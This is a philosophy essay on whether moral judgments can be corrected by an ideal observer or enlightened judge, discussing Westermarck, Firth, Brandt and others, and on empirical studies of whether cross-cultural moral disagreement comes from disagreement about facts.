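Blanshard attacked Westermarck's theory itself. On his reading, when a person who accepts the theory calls an act wrong, he is reporting that it tends to arouse his disapproval. People seldom misreport their own disapproval, so they could hardly ever make a moral mistake. John Wilkes Booth approved of shooting Lincoln, so his judgment that it was right would have been true. A man who condemned euthanasia but accepted it after hearing the arguments could not say he had been wrong before, because he had described his feelings correctly both times. If Blanshard is right, the theory largely undermines the unexhausted-capacity claim, because there would be almost no standard that a present judgment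 could fail to meet.

Stroup defends Westermarck by distinguishing the ordinary speaker from the theorist. Westermarck accepted that ordinary people mean more by "wrong" than that they disapprove, but he thought this extra meaning was an illusion. He kept using moral words himself, as people still talk of sunrise without believing the sun goes round the earth. Moore objected that on this theory, calling one man's morality higher than another's could only mean "it is mine", and Westermarck agreed. Stroup's defence shows that an appeal to ordinary meaning can't refute Westermarck, but it gives the theorist no way to call his own past judgment mistaken unless he had been wrong about the facts.

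Blanshard also pointed out that Westermarck himself appealed to an enlightened judge. In the opening pages of *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08), Westermarck wrote that many customs began in mere likes and dislikes, to which "a scrutinizing and enlightened judge" can attach little importance. Blanshard concluded that Westermarck really believed some conduct to be objectively better than other conduct, despite his theory. When Westermarck reused the passage in 1932, he called the judge only "scrutinizing". One possible answer to Blanshard is Westermarck's claim that no unprejudiced person can help changing his views once persuaded that they have no basis in fact. This is a prediction about how feelings will change, and it doesn't commit Westermarck to objective values. But "unprejudiced" needs defining as much as "developed" does.

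Blanshard's most useful point for defining an enlightened judge concerns impartiality, which Westermarck himself treated as the mark of a moral emotion. Blanshard argues that when a careless driver rams a man's car and drives off, the man can't use anger alone to separate what matters in the case from the fact that it was *his* car. He has to apply a principle, which takes intelligence. If Blanshard is right, people can disqualify a feeling without asking whether they share it. Colin can ask himself whether he would be as calm if a neighbour had smacked his daughter in the same way and for the same reason. If he wouldn't be, and can't point to a relevant difference, he has found a fault that Ruth can recognise without agreeing with him about smacking.

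### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) gives the best-known definition of a judge meant to be acceptable to people of any moral outlook. Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer, if one existed, would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. He worked out the observer's qualities by imagining a perfected version of what people already treat as good procedure in moral questions, such as asking someone with no stake in the matter.

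Richard Brandt, who became one of Firth's main critics, saw a good deal in favour of the ideal observer theory. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes his list of its merits. The theory explains why people abandon earlier opinions they blame on self-interest or ignorance, and it gives feeling a central place in ethics while still allowing moral opinions to be mistaken. John Wilkes Booth's approval of Lincoln's assassination, for example, would not make it right, because Booth was nothing like an ideal observer.

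Firth's observer is omniscient only about non-moral facts, because a judge who already knew which acts were right would be no help in defining rightness. Brandt suggested that the observer need only know facts that would make a difference to his reaction. Firth answered that a second, omniscient observer would then be needed to tell the first which facts those are. Brandt also worried that a being who knew everything could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious, so his emotional life might be too unlike ours for his reactions to guide us. Jaśtal (2007) takes this worry seriously in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*. If a child ran in front of a car, an observer who knew the car would stop would not be frightened, and he might judge a frightened father too harshly.

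Firth's next condition is meant to prevent this. The observer is "omnipercipient", meaning that he imagines everything he knows as vividly as if he were perceiving it. People already disqualify themselves from judging when they can't picture what a situation is like for those in it, and Firth thought that we often treat strangers worse than brothers because we imagine the strangers' joys and sorrows less vividly. This condition is his version of refined perception. Unlike Hume's spectator, Firth's observer doesn't have to correct for distance. When Ruth complains that Colin has never properly imagined being a child hit by the person she runs to, she is saying that he falls short of this standard.

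The standard also applies to Ruth. The observer has to imagine the father's terror, the child's terror and the shock of the driver who braked. He also has to imagine the later lives of children whom a smack kept out of the road, and of those whose parents went from light smacks to heavier ones. Jaśtal doubts that a recognisably human mind could do this and still react for itself. If the observer shares everyone's feelings equally, he may lose his own reaction, but if he holds back to keep it, he no longer fully grasps what they feel. The doubt seems overstated for small cases, since a mother can feel for both of her quarrelling children and still decide between them. But she probably relies on some idea of fairness, which Firth can't give his observer without building in a moral view.

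Firth divides impartiality into being disinterested and being dispassionate, and he defines both without moral words. He starts from properties, such as being Colin's daughter, that can't be defined without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". A person has a particular interest in something if he wants it, believes it has such a property, and would want it less if he didn't believe so. A disinterested observer has no such interests. A dispassionate one can't feel emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred, which are directed at particular individuals as such. The observer can therefore care about the child's safety, but not because she is Colin's. He may still approve of parents who put their own children first, because this approval can apply to all parents alike.

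The observer must also be consistent, reacting to the same kind of act in the same way each time, and is otherwise a normal human being. Jaśtal observes that defenders of the theory seem to take "normal" to mean average, whatever the period or culture, which assumes that human nature has a common core from which moral reactions come.

### Whether two ideal observers could differ

Brandt's own standard was less demanding, and real people can meet it. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he thought an attitude was "qualified" to count in moral questions only if it was impartial, informed by a vivid awareness of the relevant facts, not caused by an abnormal state of mind such as grief or exhaustion, and compatible with holding a consistent set of general principles. Colin's approval of the smack might not qualify at the roadside, when his heart is pounding, but it could qualify on a quiet evening a week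 later. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, notes that Brandt used this standard mainly to decide whether moral judgments are correct, while Firth was analysing what moral words mean.

Brandt objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. He cited evidence from psychology and anthropology, including his own fieldwork among the Hopi, that people from different cultures might still disagree even if they had the same information and nothing to gain. Jaśtal adds that Firth's conditions leave temperament open, such as a person's appetite for risk or liking for a quiet life. He borrows an example from the philosopher Włodzimierz Galewicz, the fear of suffering and death. An observer without this fear would hardly be human, but the conditions don't specify how strong it should be or whether he should fear suffering more than death.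 One observer might approve of a doctor who helps a man in severe pain to die while another is horrified, and adding a proper amount of fear to the conditions would mean taking sides between them in advance.

If that happened, the doctor's act would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition, because an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. Thomas Carson concluded in *The Status of Morality* (1984), which Ben-Moshe quotes, that if ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, then only some moral questions have an objectively correct answer.

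Firth replied to Brandt that observers who met the listed conditions would also become alike in other ways. He thought that people who knew everything, imagined it all vividly and favoured nobody would come to fear pain and death in the same fitting way. He added that no anthropologist could show that people's moral differences have causes beyond ignorance, self-interest and poor imagination. Jaśtal agrees, but points out that nobody could show the opposite either. There are no ideal observers to examine, so everyone who imagines one extrapolates from his own reactions. Westermarck's charge therefore returns in a less obvious form. Ruth no longer defines an enlightened judge as someone who agrees with her, but she still concludes that he would agree whenever she imagines what he would feel.

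Kawall is more optimistic. He argues that we can predict an omniscient observer's reactions without being omniscient, just as we can predict a bat's behavior without having echolocation. Our predictions only need to be reliable, not certain. He also sees no reason to fear that the observer would condemn a white lie because of the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He seems right about such bizarre facts, and about torture, where nearly everyone makes the same prediction. But we can check predictions about bats by watching bats. Ruth and Colin make opposite predictions about the observer, and neither can show that their past predictions about him were right.

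Charles Taliaferro argued against Carson on this question in 1988, and Carson replied the following year in *Could Ideal Observers Disagree?* In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, Taliaferro recommends working out the ideal moral point of view from our ordinary moral judgments and our best intuitions about the nature of morality. Anyone would probably have to begin this way. But it also makes agreement easier to reach, because we can exclude a dissenting observer for violating those intuitions, even though only one side of the disagreement may hold them.

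### Thin and thick conditions

Firth and Brandt tried to rely on thin conditions, which improve a judge without moral content, as knowledge and consistency do. Thick conditions build moral content in, for example by requiring benevolence or proper sensitivity. The difficulty that both kinds face can be set out as an argument:

1. A definition of an enlightened judge contains either thin conditions alone or at least one thick condition.
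2. Two judges can meet every thin condition and still react differently, because knowledge, consistency and freedom from favouritism don't determine how much a judge cares about each thing he knows.
3. A thick condition can guarantee agreement only by disqualifying judges who care about the wrong things, or about the right things in the wrong proportions.
4. People who disagree about a moral question often also disagree about which things and proportions are wrong.
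5. So a definition either leaves room for judges to diverge or secures their agreement by a stipulation that one side of the dispute may have no reason to accept.

The thin conditions don't guarantee by definition that judges will agree. Those who met only these conditions might still all agree if people have similar feelings once ignorance and self-interest are gone, as Firth expected. But that would be a fact about human beings, and the evidence for it would have to come from outside the definition.

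The second premise needs an example, because imagining something vividly may seem enough to make a person care about the right things. Suppose an observer knows everything about the smack, including how long it stings and how much less likely the child now is to run into the road. He imagines the sting as vividly as if it were on his own legs, but he has no compassion, so suffering doesn't trouble him. Requiring impartiality doesn't exclude him, because he treats everyone's pain equally, by giving it no weight.

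Someone could object that a being like this would feel neither approval nor disapproval, and so would not be judging at all. This objection rules out an observer who is indifferent to everything, but not one who loves order and obedience regardless of who benefits. That observer would approve of the smack, and of a much harder one if it worked better.

Someone who really imagines another person's pain may still not want it to stop. A torturer needs a good idea of what his victim feels, and uses it to hurt him more. Perhaps he has imagined the pain only from the outside, since imagining a burn from the inside includes wanting it to stop. But wanting the pain to stop while imagining oneself as the victim is different from wanting, as an observer, that the victim's pain stop. An omnipercipient observer would also have to imagine the torturer's enjoyment.

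Firth requires the ideal observer to be "otherwise normal", so he could exclude the lover of order on the grounds that normal people mind when others suffer. But if "normal" means average, the observer has only average compassion, and in slave-owning societies the average free person had very little for slaves. If it means as compassionate as a person ought to be, the condition is thick, because it already includes a moral judgment.

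Kawall sketches an openly thick version of the theory, on which an act is right if an unimpaired, omniscient and virtuous observer would deem it right. He accepts that this version needs an independent account of the virtues. He suggests looking at exemplary people to learn what such an observer would approve of, and discusses Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and set up a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. People who disagree about much else can still recognise that Day was compassionate, so she partly passes Westermarck's test. But exemplary people disagree with one another. Day remained a pacifist throughout the Second World War, while many compassionate and well-informed people thought it right to fight Hitler.

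Adam Smith's impartial spectator lies somewhere between Firth's observer and Kawall's. Ben-Moshe, who defends a version of it, asks whether such a spectator might be cruel and so need benevolence as well. Ben-Moshe thinks that sufficient knowledge, impartiality and sympathy make this addition unnecessary, partly because Smith held that people enjoy sympathising with others and are hurt when they can't. The lover of order would then not qualify, because he lacks sympathy. Ben-Moshe admits that including sympathy depends on already being committed to connecting morality with certain features of human nature. Most people share that commitment, but someone who thought morality was fundamentally about order would not.

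### What judging commits a person to

Constitutivists hope to escape the dilemma by deriving the conditions from what moral judging is. A chess player doesn't need to be persuaded to move bishops diagonally, because moving them any other way isn't playing chess. If moral judging has conditions like this, anyone who makes moral judgments has already accepted them, whichever side they are on.

Impartiality is the most likely candidate. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected to Firth that it is a moral question whether two cases deserve the same treatment when they differ only in who is involved. On Firth's theory, he argued, only the observer's reactions could answer it. Frank Chapman Sharp had earlier offered a possible answer. He thought that what is right for one person is by definition right for anyone else in the same conditions, so a man who exempted himself merely for being himself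 would not be making a moral judgment. Jaśtal finds this too controversial to take as obvious, and notes that Sharp offered no proof.

Ben-Moshe starts from a smaller commitment. Even a slaveholder, he argues, thinks that a judge who weighs the competing claims of fellow slaveholders should be impartial. People come to extend this impartiality to everyone gradually, as they learn more about those they had left out and imagine first being in their situation and then being one of them. His example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton wrote in 1788 that he had often slept safely in African towns behind a door that was only a mat, and he used what he had seen there to rebut the claim that Africans lacked finer feelings. He also told of a crewman who threw a slave's baby overboard because its crying disturbed his sleep, and trusted that any tender mother who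 thought of it would pity the slaves.

Newton's life supports the unexhausted-capacity claim better than it supports a definition of the judge. He had much of this knowledge decades before he published the essay, and he went on captaining slave ships after his religious conversion. Ben-Moshe accepts that not everyone would take the path he describes. A slaveholder might learn everything Newton knew, imagine it vividly and still deny that a slave's interests count equally with his own. If he says "because they are slaves and I am not", Ben-Moshe can accuse him of limiting his impartiality arbitrarily, but the slaveholder may not care. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch raised a general version of this objection against attempts to derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Someone who learns that an activity has a rule he dislikes can take up a very similar activity without the rule.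 The slaveholder would have to stop calling his judgments moral, but he could go on owning slaves.

The lover of order is an even harder case for the constitutivist, because he breaks no rule of judging. He treats like cases alike, asks for no exemption, and would accept a beating himself if it improved discipline. To exclude him, the constitutivist would have to show that nobody can make a moral judgment without caring about suffering. Yet people have made what look like moral judgments about purity, honour and obedience while giving little thought to who got hurt.

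But a thick condition begs the question only against people who reject it. Neither Ruth nor Colin would want the lover of order to decide their case, even though he would decide it in Colin's favour. They can therefore require the judge to be compassionate without begging the question against each other, and they would agree about many of the people this excludes, including Colin's uncle. They would find it harder to agree on how compassionate the judge should be and what experiences he should have learned compassion from. Colin would want someone who had once pulled a child out of the road, while Ruth would want someone who still remembered being a small child.

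## How much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts

If the facts about smacking settled their disagreement, Ruth and Colin would hardly need to agree on a judge. Ruth thinks Colin is mistaken about the long-term effects of smacking. If he came to agree with her, he might stop smacking without becoming any more compassionate or fair-minded.

Many philosophers have hoped that most moral disagreement is like this. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, collects several examples, including the moral realist Richard Boyd's prediction that agreement about non-moral matters would remove almost all disagreement over ordinary moral issues. The reasoning behind such predictions is roughly this:

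1. People everywhere have much the same basic moral concerns. They count suffering against an act, for example, and benefits in its favour.
2. They reach different verdicts mainly because they have different beliefs about what an act involves or what will come of it.
3. When someone corrects a belief of this kind, the verdict that rested on it changes too.
4. So if people shared all the relevant knowledge, most of their moral differences would disappear.

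### Ann and Ben

The first step can be true and the conclusion false, because two people can share every concern and still weigh those concerns differently. Suppose Ann and Ben run a care home and have to decide whether to lock its doors at night. Locked doors stop confused residents from wandering into the road, but they frighten people who find they can't get out. Ann and Ben each approve of an act when

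w × benefit > (1 − w) × harm

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to benefits, and 1 − w is the weight that person gives to harms. Ann's w is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4.

Ann and Ben both put the harm of locking the doors at 3. Ben believes the benefit is 4. For him the benefit counts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the harm for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so he opposes locking them. Ann has read the night staff's log and knows the benefit is 10. When Ben reads the log too, the benefit counts for 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than 1.8, and he changes his mind. They now agree, though Ben still gives more weight to harm than Ann does.

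A year later the home takes in several people who panic behind locked doors, and the harm rises to 10, while the benefit stays at 10. For Ann the benefit counts for 6 and the harm for 4, so she would keep locking the doors. Ben's figures are reversed, so he would stop locking them. They disagree even though they agree on every fact and have no more information to share.

Ann approves whenever the benefit is more than two-thirds of the harm, while Ben approves only when it is more than one and a half times the harm. Once they know the facts, they will agree about any act whose benefits and harms are very unequal and disagree about closer cases. If the same is true of people in general, many questions will stop being controversial once the facts come out, and those that well-informed people still dispute are likely to include many close cases.

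Shared knowledge can also end an agreement, because factual mistakes presumably hide some moral disagreements as well as causing others. If Ann and Ben had both failed to notice how badly the new residents were taking it, both would have kept locking the doors, and learning the truth would have divided them.

The example may be unfair to the argument because it treats each person's weights as fixed. If vivid knowledge moved everyone's weights towards the same number, as Firth hoped it would in his ideal observers, shared knowledge would remove even the close disagreements. But Ann might give more weight to harm after sitting up one night with a resident who was beating on the door, or just as easily give more weight to benefits after visiting a resident who had been hit by a car.

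### The same act under different beliefs

Westermarck spent much of his career asking why moral ideas differ so much and yet so often agree. In *Morality Made Visible*, Pipatti traces the question to a debate about how kindly to treat a wrongdoer, in which the participants could not agree even after careful reflection.

Westermarck, in *Ethical Relativity*, sorted the causes of moral variation into two groups. The first includes differences in people's knowledge of the consequences of their actions, in their religious and magical beliefs, and in the conditions they live under. He accepted that moral differences with these causes are compatible with objective moral truth. The other causes are emotional, and the most important is how far people's sympathy extends. Societies of very different kinds condemn killing and theft among their own members, but many have cared far less about what happens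 to strangers. Since Westermarck traced moral judgments to emotions, he thought differences of this second kind counted against moral objectivity.

Indifference to strangers may not belong wholly in the second group. The Gifford Lectures' *Moral Progress* describes ignorance as the greatest barrier to people recognising one another as persons, because it causes fear and suspicion. It attributes the improvement in moral ideals mainly to more accurate knowledge and more contact between people, for example through trade, and only to a lesser extent to new powers of moral insight. This fits the unexhausted-capacity claim, since on this account people already had a greater capacity for moral insight than their circumstances let them use.

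But one of his own examples suggests that knowledge is not always enough. The Crow of the American plains were friendly and cooperative among themselves, but they prized military virtues that required enemies. The lecturer says that their whole scale of values collapsed when the United States government forbade them to fight their neighbours. On this account, the Crow changed because they were forced to stop fighting, without having to learn anything new about their neighbours. A people who knew their enemies well might still have thought that a life without war was not worth much.

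The psychologist Karl Duncker gave a different reason to think that moral variation is smaller than it looks. In a 1939 article on ethical relativity, he argued that people in different societies are often judging different acts that only look alike from outside. For example, medieval Christians condemned charging interest on a loan, and modern people accept it. Duncker pointed out that people once borrowed mostly out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting their misfortune. A modern business borrows to make more money, and the lender takes a fair share of the profit. The two societies have the same attitude to exploitation, but charging interest has a different meaning in each.

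The psychologist Solomon Asch also thought that most social acts lose their meaning outside their setting (1952, quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *Solomon Asch*). He discussed societies in which people killed their ageing parents. If they believed that people live on after death in the state of health they died in, a son who killed his father before the father grew feeble was looking after him, with much the same aim as a modern son who gets his father to a heart specialist in good time.

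This reasoning could explain away every moral disagreement if any difference in judgment counts as proof that the act means different things to the two societies. It therefore needs evidence about the act's meaning that doesn't come from the judgment itself. Duncker's example does well by this standard. His explanation implies that modern people should still object to interest when the borrower is desperate, and many do object to payday lenders who charge the poor high rates. Asch's example depends on whether the sons really held the belief and whether they killed their fathers because of it. A family might instead have killed an old man because they could not feed him through the winter, and found the belief consoling.

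In the early 1990s the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb ran experiments to test whether moral judgments depend on factual beliefs. She asked children, adolescents and young adults to judge acts such as a father hitting his son for misbehaving, and varied the factual assumptions behind them. Participants who thought hitting was a good way to teach a child judged the father differently from those who thought it taught nothing, and participants tended to revise their judgments when she asked them to suppose the opposite. They still thought it was wrong to hurt somebody for no good reason. In related work, participants judged customs in other cultures, such as beating a child to drive out an evil spirit believed to make him misbehave. They were more tolerant of a harmful custom when it was based on a different factual belief than when it was based on a different moral belief.

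Wainryb's results support the claim that many people think their verdicts on hitting depend partly on its effects, and they apply directly to Ruth and Colin. They support the third step of the argument less well, because supposing that hitting doesn't work is different from finding out that it doesn't. Colin might agree that smacking would be wrong if it didn't work, but still doubt every study that found it didn't.

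### Birds on a string

Richard Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi to find out how much moral disagreement would survive agreement on the facts. He could seldom learn this from ordinary ethnographies, because their authors recorded what people condemned without establishing which religious or other beliefs lay behind it. John Doris and his co-authors describe Brandt's most notable example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One informant told Brandt, "Nobody objects to this."

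Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why nobody objected. His informants did not think animals were incapable of feeling pain, and they did not expect the birds to be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference in attitude towards animal suffering.

In 1997 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's point against Brandt. She argued that if acts and words take their meaning from a whole way of life, an outsider can't be certain that he and his informants are judging the same thing. She thought nobody who claims to have found a moral disagreement between cultures that no argument could resolve can overcome this difficulty. Doris and his co-authors answer that if observation and interviews are this unreliable, nobody can use them to show underlying agreement between cultures either. They think she is too pessimistic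 and suggest judging each study on its merits.

Brandt's example has some weaknesses that don't depend on Moody-Adams's general argument. His evidence that the Hopi had no relevant factual belief depends on the questions he asked, and informants may not mention what seems to them too obvious to say. One informant's "nobody" may also include people who had never thought about it. Moody-Adams stressed that cultures are not neat units with a single opinion each. Smyth replies that disagreement among human beings is enough for a sceptic about moral knowledge. But Brandt's comparison depends a good deal on whether most Hopi approved of the game, tolerated it in children or had just not considered it. Many of the Americans with whom he compared them would have pitied the bird on the string but still eaten chicken.

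### Insults and honour

Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich thought a better case could be found among people with much more in common. They relied on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who in 1996 compared white non-Hispanic men in the American South with those in the North. Nisbett and Cohen argued that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary, or look weak. They traced this culture to the herding peoples from remote parts of Britain who settled there. Herds are much easier to steal than land, and where no sheriff was near, a reputation for ferocity protected a man's animals.

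White southern men were more likely than other white men to be involved in killings that grew out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies. In surveys, white southerners were more likely to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and to say that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man".

Nisbett and Cohen also sent letters to hundreds of employers around the country from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one conviction. In one version, he had fought and killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies the researchers rated, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer. Replies to the car thief did not differ by region, so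 southerners were not just more forgiving towards criminals in general. One southern employer told the killer that anyone could have ended up in his situation and invited him to stop by, while no northern employer wrote anything as warm.

In a laboratory experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples before and after walking down a narrow corridor, where a man secretly working for the researchers bumped into some of them and called each one an "asshole". The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 40 per cent in students who were not insulted, whether they were northerners or southerners. It rose about twice as much in insulted southerners, while the insult made little difference to northerners. Testosterone followed a similar pattern, rising about three times as much in insulted southerners as in southerners who were not insulted.

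Doris and his co-authors consider what a realist might say about these differences. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain them, since a southerner can apply the code of honour to everybody, as the employers apparently did for a stranger from Michigan. There is also no sign that southerners reason less well, and northerners and southerners presumably agree on the facts, for example that "asshole" is an insult. A southerner who became vividly aware of how many deaths the code causes might give it up, or he might say that honour is worth those deaths. Doris and his co-authors think it is up to the realist to show that he would not say this. They call their conclusions tentative.

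Several critics, including Brian Leiter, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, doubt that these results show a disagreement about what is permissible. An employer can feel sorry for a man who killed someone in a bar and still think he should have walked away. Cortisol levels are even weaker evidence, because an insulted southerner who firmly believes that retaliation is wrong might produce just as much of the hormone. The survey answers are the best evidence of a difference in judgment, though they may partly reflect how strongly people disapprove of violence rather than whether they disapprove of it.

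The claim that the two sides agree on the facts also needs more support. Even if they agree about what an insult is, they may disagree about what happens to a man who ignores one. If a southerner believes that people will go on to cheat him and bully his children, then, like Ben before he read the log, he has a different estimate of what an act achieves. That belief was probably true for an eighteenth-century herdsman. It may be false for a man who has police nearby, and in that case better information could change his verdict. But he might think that he ought to answer an insult regardless of the consequences, and then evidence about those consequences would make no difference. We can't tell from the letters and saliva samples which kind of southerner is more common.

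### An innocent man and a riot

A comparison of Chinese and American students comes closer to holding the facts constant. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes the experiment, which Doris and Plakias reported using unpublished data from Kaiping Peng and others. American undergraduates of European descent and Chinese undergraduates read a case that philosophers call "the magistrate and the mob". Someone has been murdered in a town with a history of ethnic violence, and the townspeople will riot and kill many others unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

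The Americans tended to say that the authorities had acted wrongly. The Chinese students tended to say that the authorities had done the right thing and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the man would suffer or whether the riots would have caused suffering. Doris and Plakias concluded that the groups did not disagree about the non-moral facts. Since the story was invented, neither group had anything to gain from its answers.

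These students look much like Ann and Ben when the benefit and the harm are both 10. Fitzpatrick uses the result to defend the realist. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students showed that they regarded the innocent man's punishment as a wrong for which somebody had to answer. He argues that both groups seem to value individual liberty and communal harmony but differ about how to trade one off against the other. He thinks this arguably troubles a realist less than a disagreement about the values themselves. He also complains that Doris and his colleagues discuss only research that found disagreement, leaving out work such as John Mikhail's, which documents striking similarities between cultures in their judgments and norms about battery.

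Shared values may be enough for a realist who only wants to show that people everywhere respond to the same moral considerations. But the innocent man still goes to prison in one country and not in the other, which is a problem for anyone who expects shared knowledge to produce shared verdicts.

Robson (2022) argues in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* that answers to this case reveal defects such as partiality, which ideal agents would not have. A student with no stake in an imaginary town may still identify more with an accused man than with the people who would die in a riot, or the reverse. Either group of students, or both, could be partial in this way. This possibility weakens the argument that the disagreement would last, but it doesn't show what impartial students would say.

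Two questions about suffering also don't cover all the facts that might matter. People often fill in a story from what they know of the world, whatever its author tells them. A student who expects a frame-up to be exposed eventually and start a worse riot has a factual reason to condemn the authorities, but a student who thinks officials can generally keep a secret does not. It is also hard to know how far apart the two groups were until other researchers can examine the answers themselves.

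### Accidents in ten societies

Fraser and Hauser thought a different study made a better case against convergence than the work on honour. In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Hauser had found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, judged causing a harm by acting no worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Urban Mayan people living nearby and Western internet users thought acting was considerably worse.

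A much larger comparison, *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016), tested whether 322 people in ten societies on six continents judged an act to be worse when someone did it on purpose. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community that represented the traditional West. Each participant heard four short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took somebody else's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment and what other people would think of him.

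Overall, intention mattered a great deal, multiplying the odds of a judgment one point more severe by 5. It multiplied them by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but by only 1.5 for the food taboo, an effect that may have been due to chance. The effect of intention was largest in the two Western societies. Intention had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Even for poisoning the well, which people everywhere thought the most harmful act, intention made little or no difference to the Himba, the Yasawans or the Hadza.

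Other stories tested excuses for hitting someone. People in virtually every society accepted self-defence, as well as needing to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes, such as breaking up a fight that turned out to be a game, were good excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. Wainryb's participants were more tolerant of harm that came from a mistaken belief, but this tolerance seems to vary between societies. No society judged a man more leniently for sincerely believing, when his community disagreed, that it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up.

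The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubted that the numbers were comparable at all. He pointed out that the Yasawans gave almost the same mild answer to every story about intention, and suggested they might have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story also took place between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. Earlier research had found that they thought it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Clark Barrett replied that some, much or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, but he defended the study as careful measurement that others could later explain.

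Barrett's concession is a large one, because Duncker would have suspected just such a difference in interpretation. But Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation. The Yasawans judged people less severely when they hit someone in self-defence or to fight a fire, so they were evidently willing to distinguish between cases when they thought the distinction mattered.

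Even if the difference in judgment is real, it may come partly from different beliefs about facts. Barrett and colleagues mention that some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons. A Yasawan who ignores intentions because he thinks nobody can know them disagrees with a Californian about psychology, but if he ignores them because he thinks guessing is disrespectful, the disagreement is moral. The researchers also mention witchcraft and the practice of holding a whole family responsible for what one member did as possible influences. Witchcraft involves beliefs about how the world works, while holding a family responsible need not involve a factual error. Their study was not designed to choose between these explanations.

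All this research records what people think now, usually without anyone trying to change their minds. Smyth argues that the actual diversity of moral views is no evidence about whether perfectly informed and rational judges would agree, because we have no idea what such judges would believe. This is reasonable if the judges know every consequence of an act, but it seems too strong for more modest improvements, such as learning what the night staff wrote in their log. If people disagree even though they share the facts that seem most relevant, that is some evidence that a few more facts wouldn't end their disagreement.

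### Reasons that come afterwards

Smyth asks instead whether factual ignorance explains the moral errors that real people have made. Whole societies have denied human equality, and someone who firmly believes in it would like to know why they were wrong and he is right. A popular answer is that they had their facts wrong. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, for instance, attributes Aristotle's defence of slavery to his false belief that non-Greeks were so inferior in intelligence that slavery was good for them. Smyth objects that Wedgwood gives no evidence that this belief led Aristotle to defend slavery.

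Smyth argues that many apparently factual beliefs are really moral ones. People on both sides of the abortion debate accept that it is seriously wrong to kill a person, but their disagreement about whether a foetus is a person isn't purely factual, because people usually decide whether to call something a person partly by deciding how one ought to treat it. Smyth thinks that "human" has often been used in the same way. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. His reason was that Jews denied the Son of God. He can't have thought they lacked human intelligence, since he was addressing them in Latin prose and trying to persuade them. The only factual belief involved, that Jews deny Christ's divinity, was true, so learning more biology would not have corrected him.

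Smyth's other main argument is that people often find factual reasons for a moral view after they have adopted it. Suppose a man says that cockroaches are awful and we ought to exterminate them because they spread disease. If someone proves that they don't, he will probably still want them exterminated, because they disgusted him all along. Smyth draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people will often keep a judgment after admitting that their reasons for it were false. Smyth's more serious example is capital punishment. Its supporters and opponents argue at length about whether it deters murderers, but he thinks few of them would change sides if they turned out to be wrong. He cites research that attributes much of the support for executions to feelings about retribution.

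To illustrate how little the factual explanation might achieve, Smyth assumes that intuition accounts for 75 per cent of moral beliefs. For two beliefs picked at random, the chance that both come from intuition is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent. The chance that both rest mainly on factual beliefs is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent, and factual ignorance could definitely explain away only the disagreements between beliefs of this second kind.

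These percentages follow from his assumption, and nobody has measured them. The calculation also assumes that the two sides of a disagreement form their beliefs independently, but people who argue about the same question probably form their views in similar ways. It also leaves out the remaining 38 per cent or so, where only one side's belief rests on facts. Correcting one person's mistake is sometimes enough to end a disagreement, as it was when Ben read the log.

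A more general difficulty is that quick feelings often depend on factual beliefs too. When the supermarket cashier told Colin about the boy's broken arm, his feeling about the smack changed at once, without any reasoning. Haidt may be right that people seldom reason their way to a moral judgment, but their judgments can still depend on factual beliefs. The man who hates cockroaches is a convenient example for Smyth because disgust is unusually hard to change. Anger often changes more easily. Most people stop being angry with a friend for missing dinner when they learn that he was in hospital.

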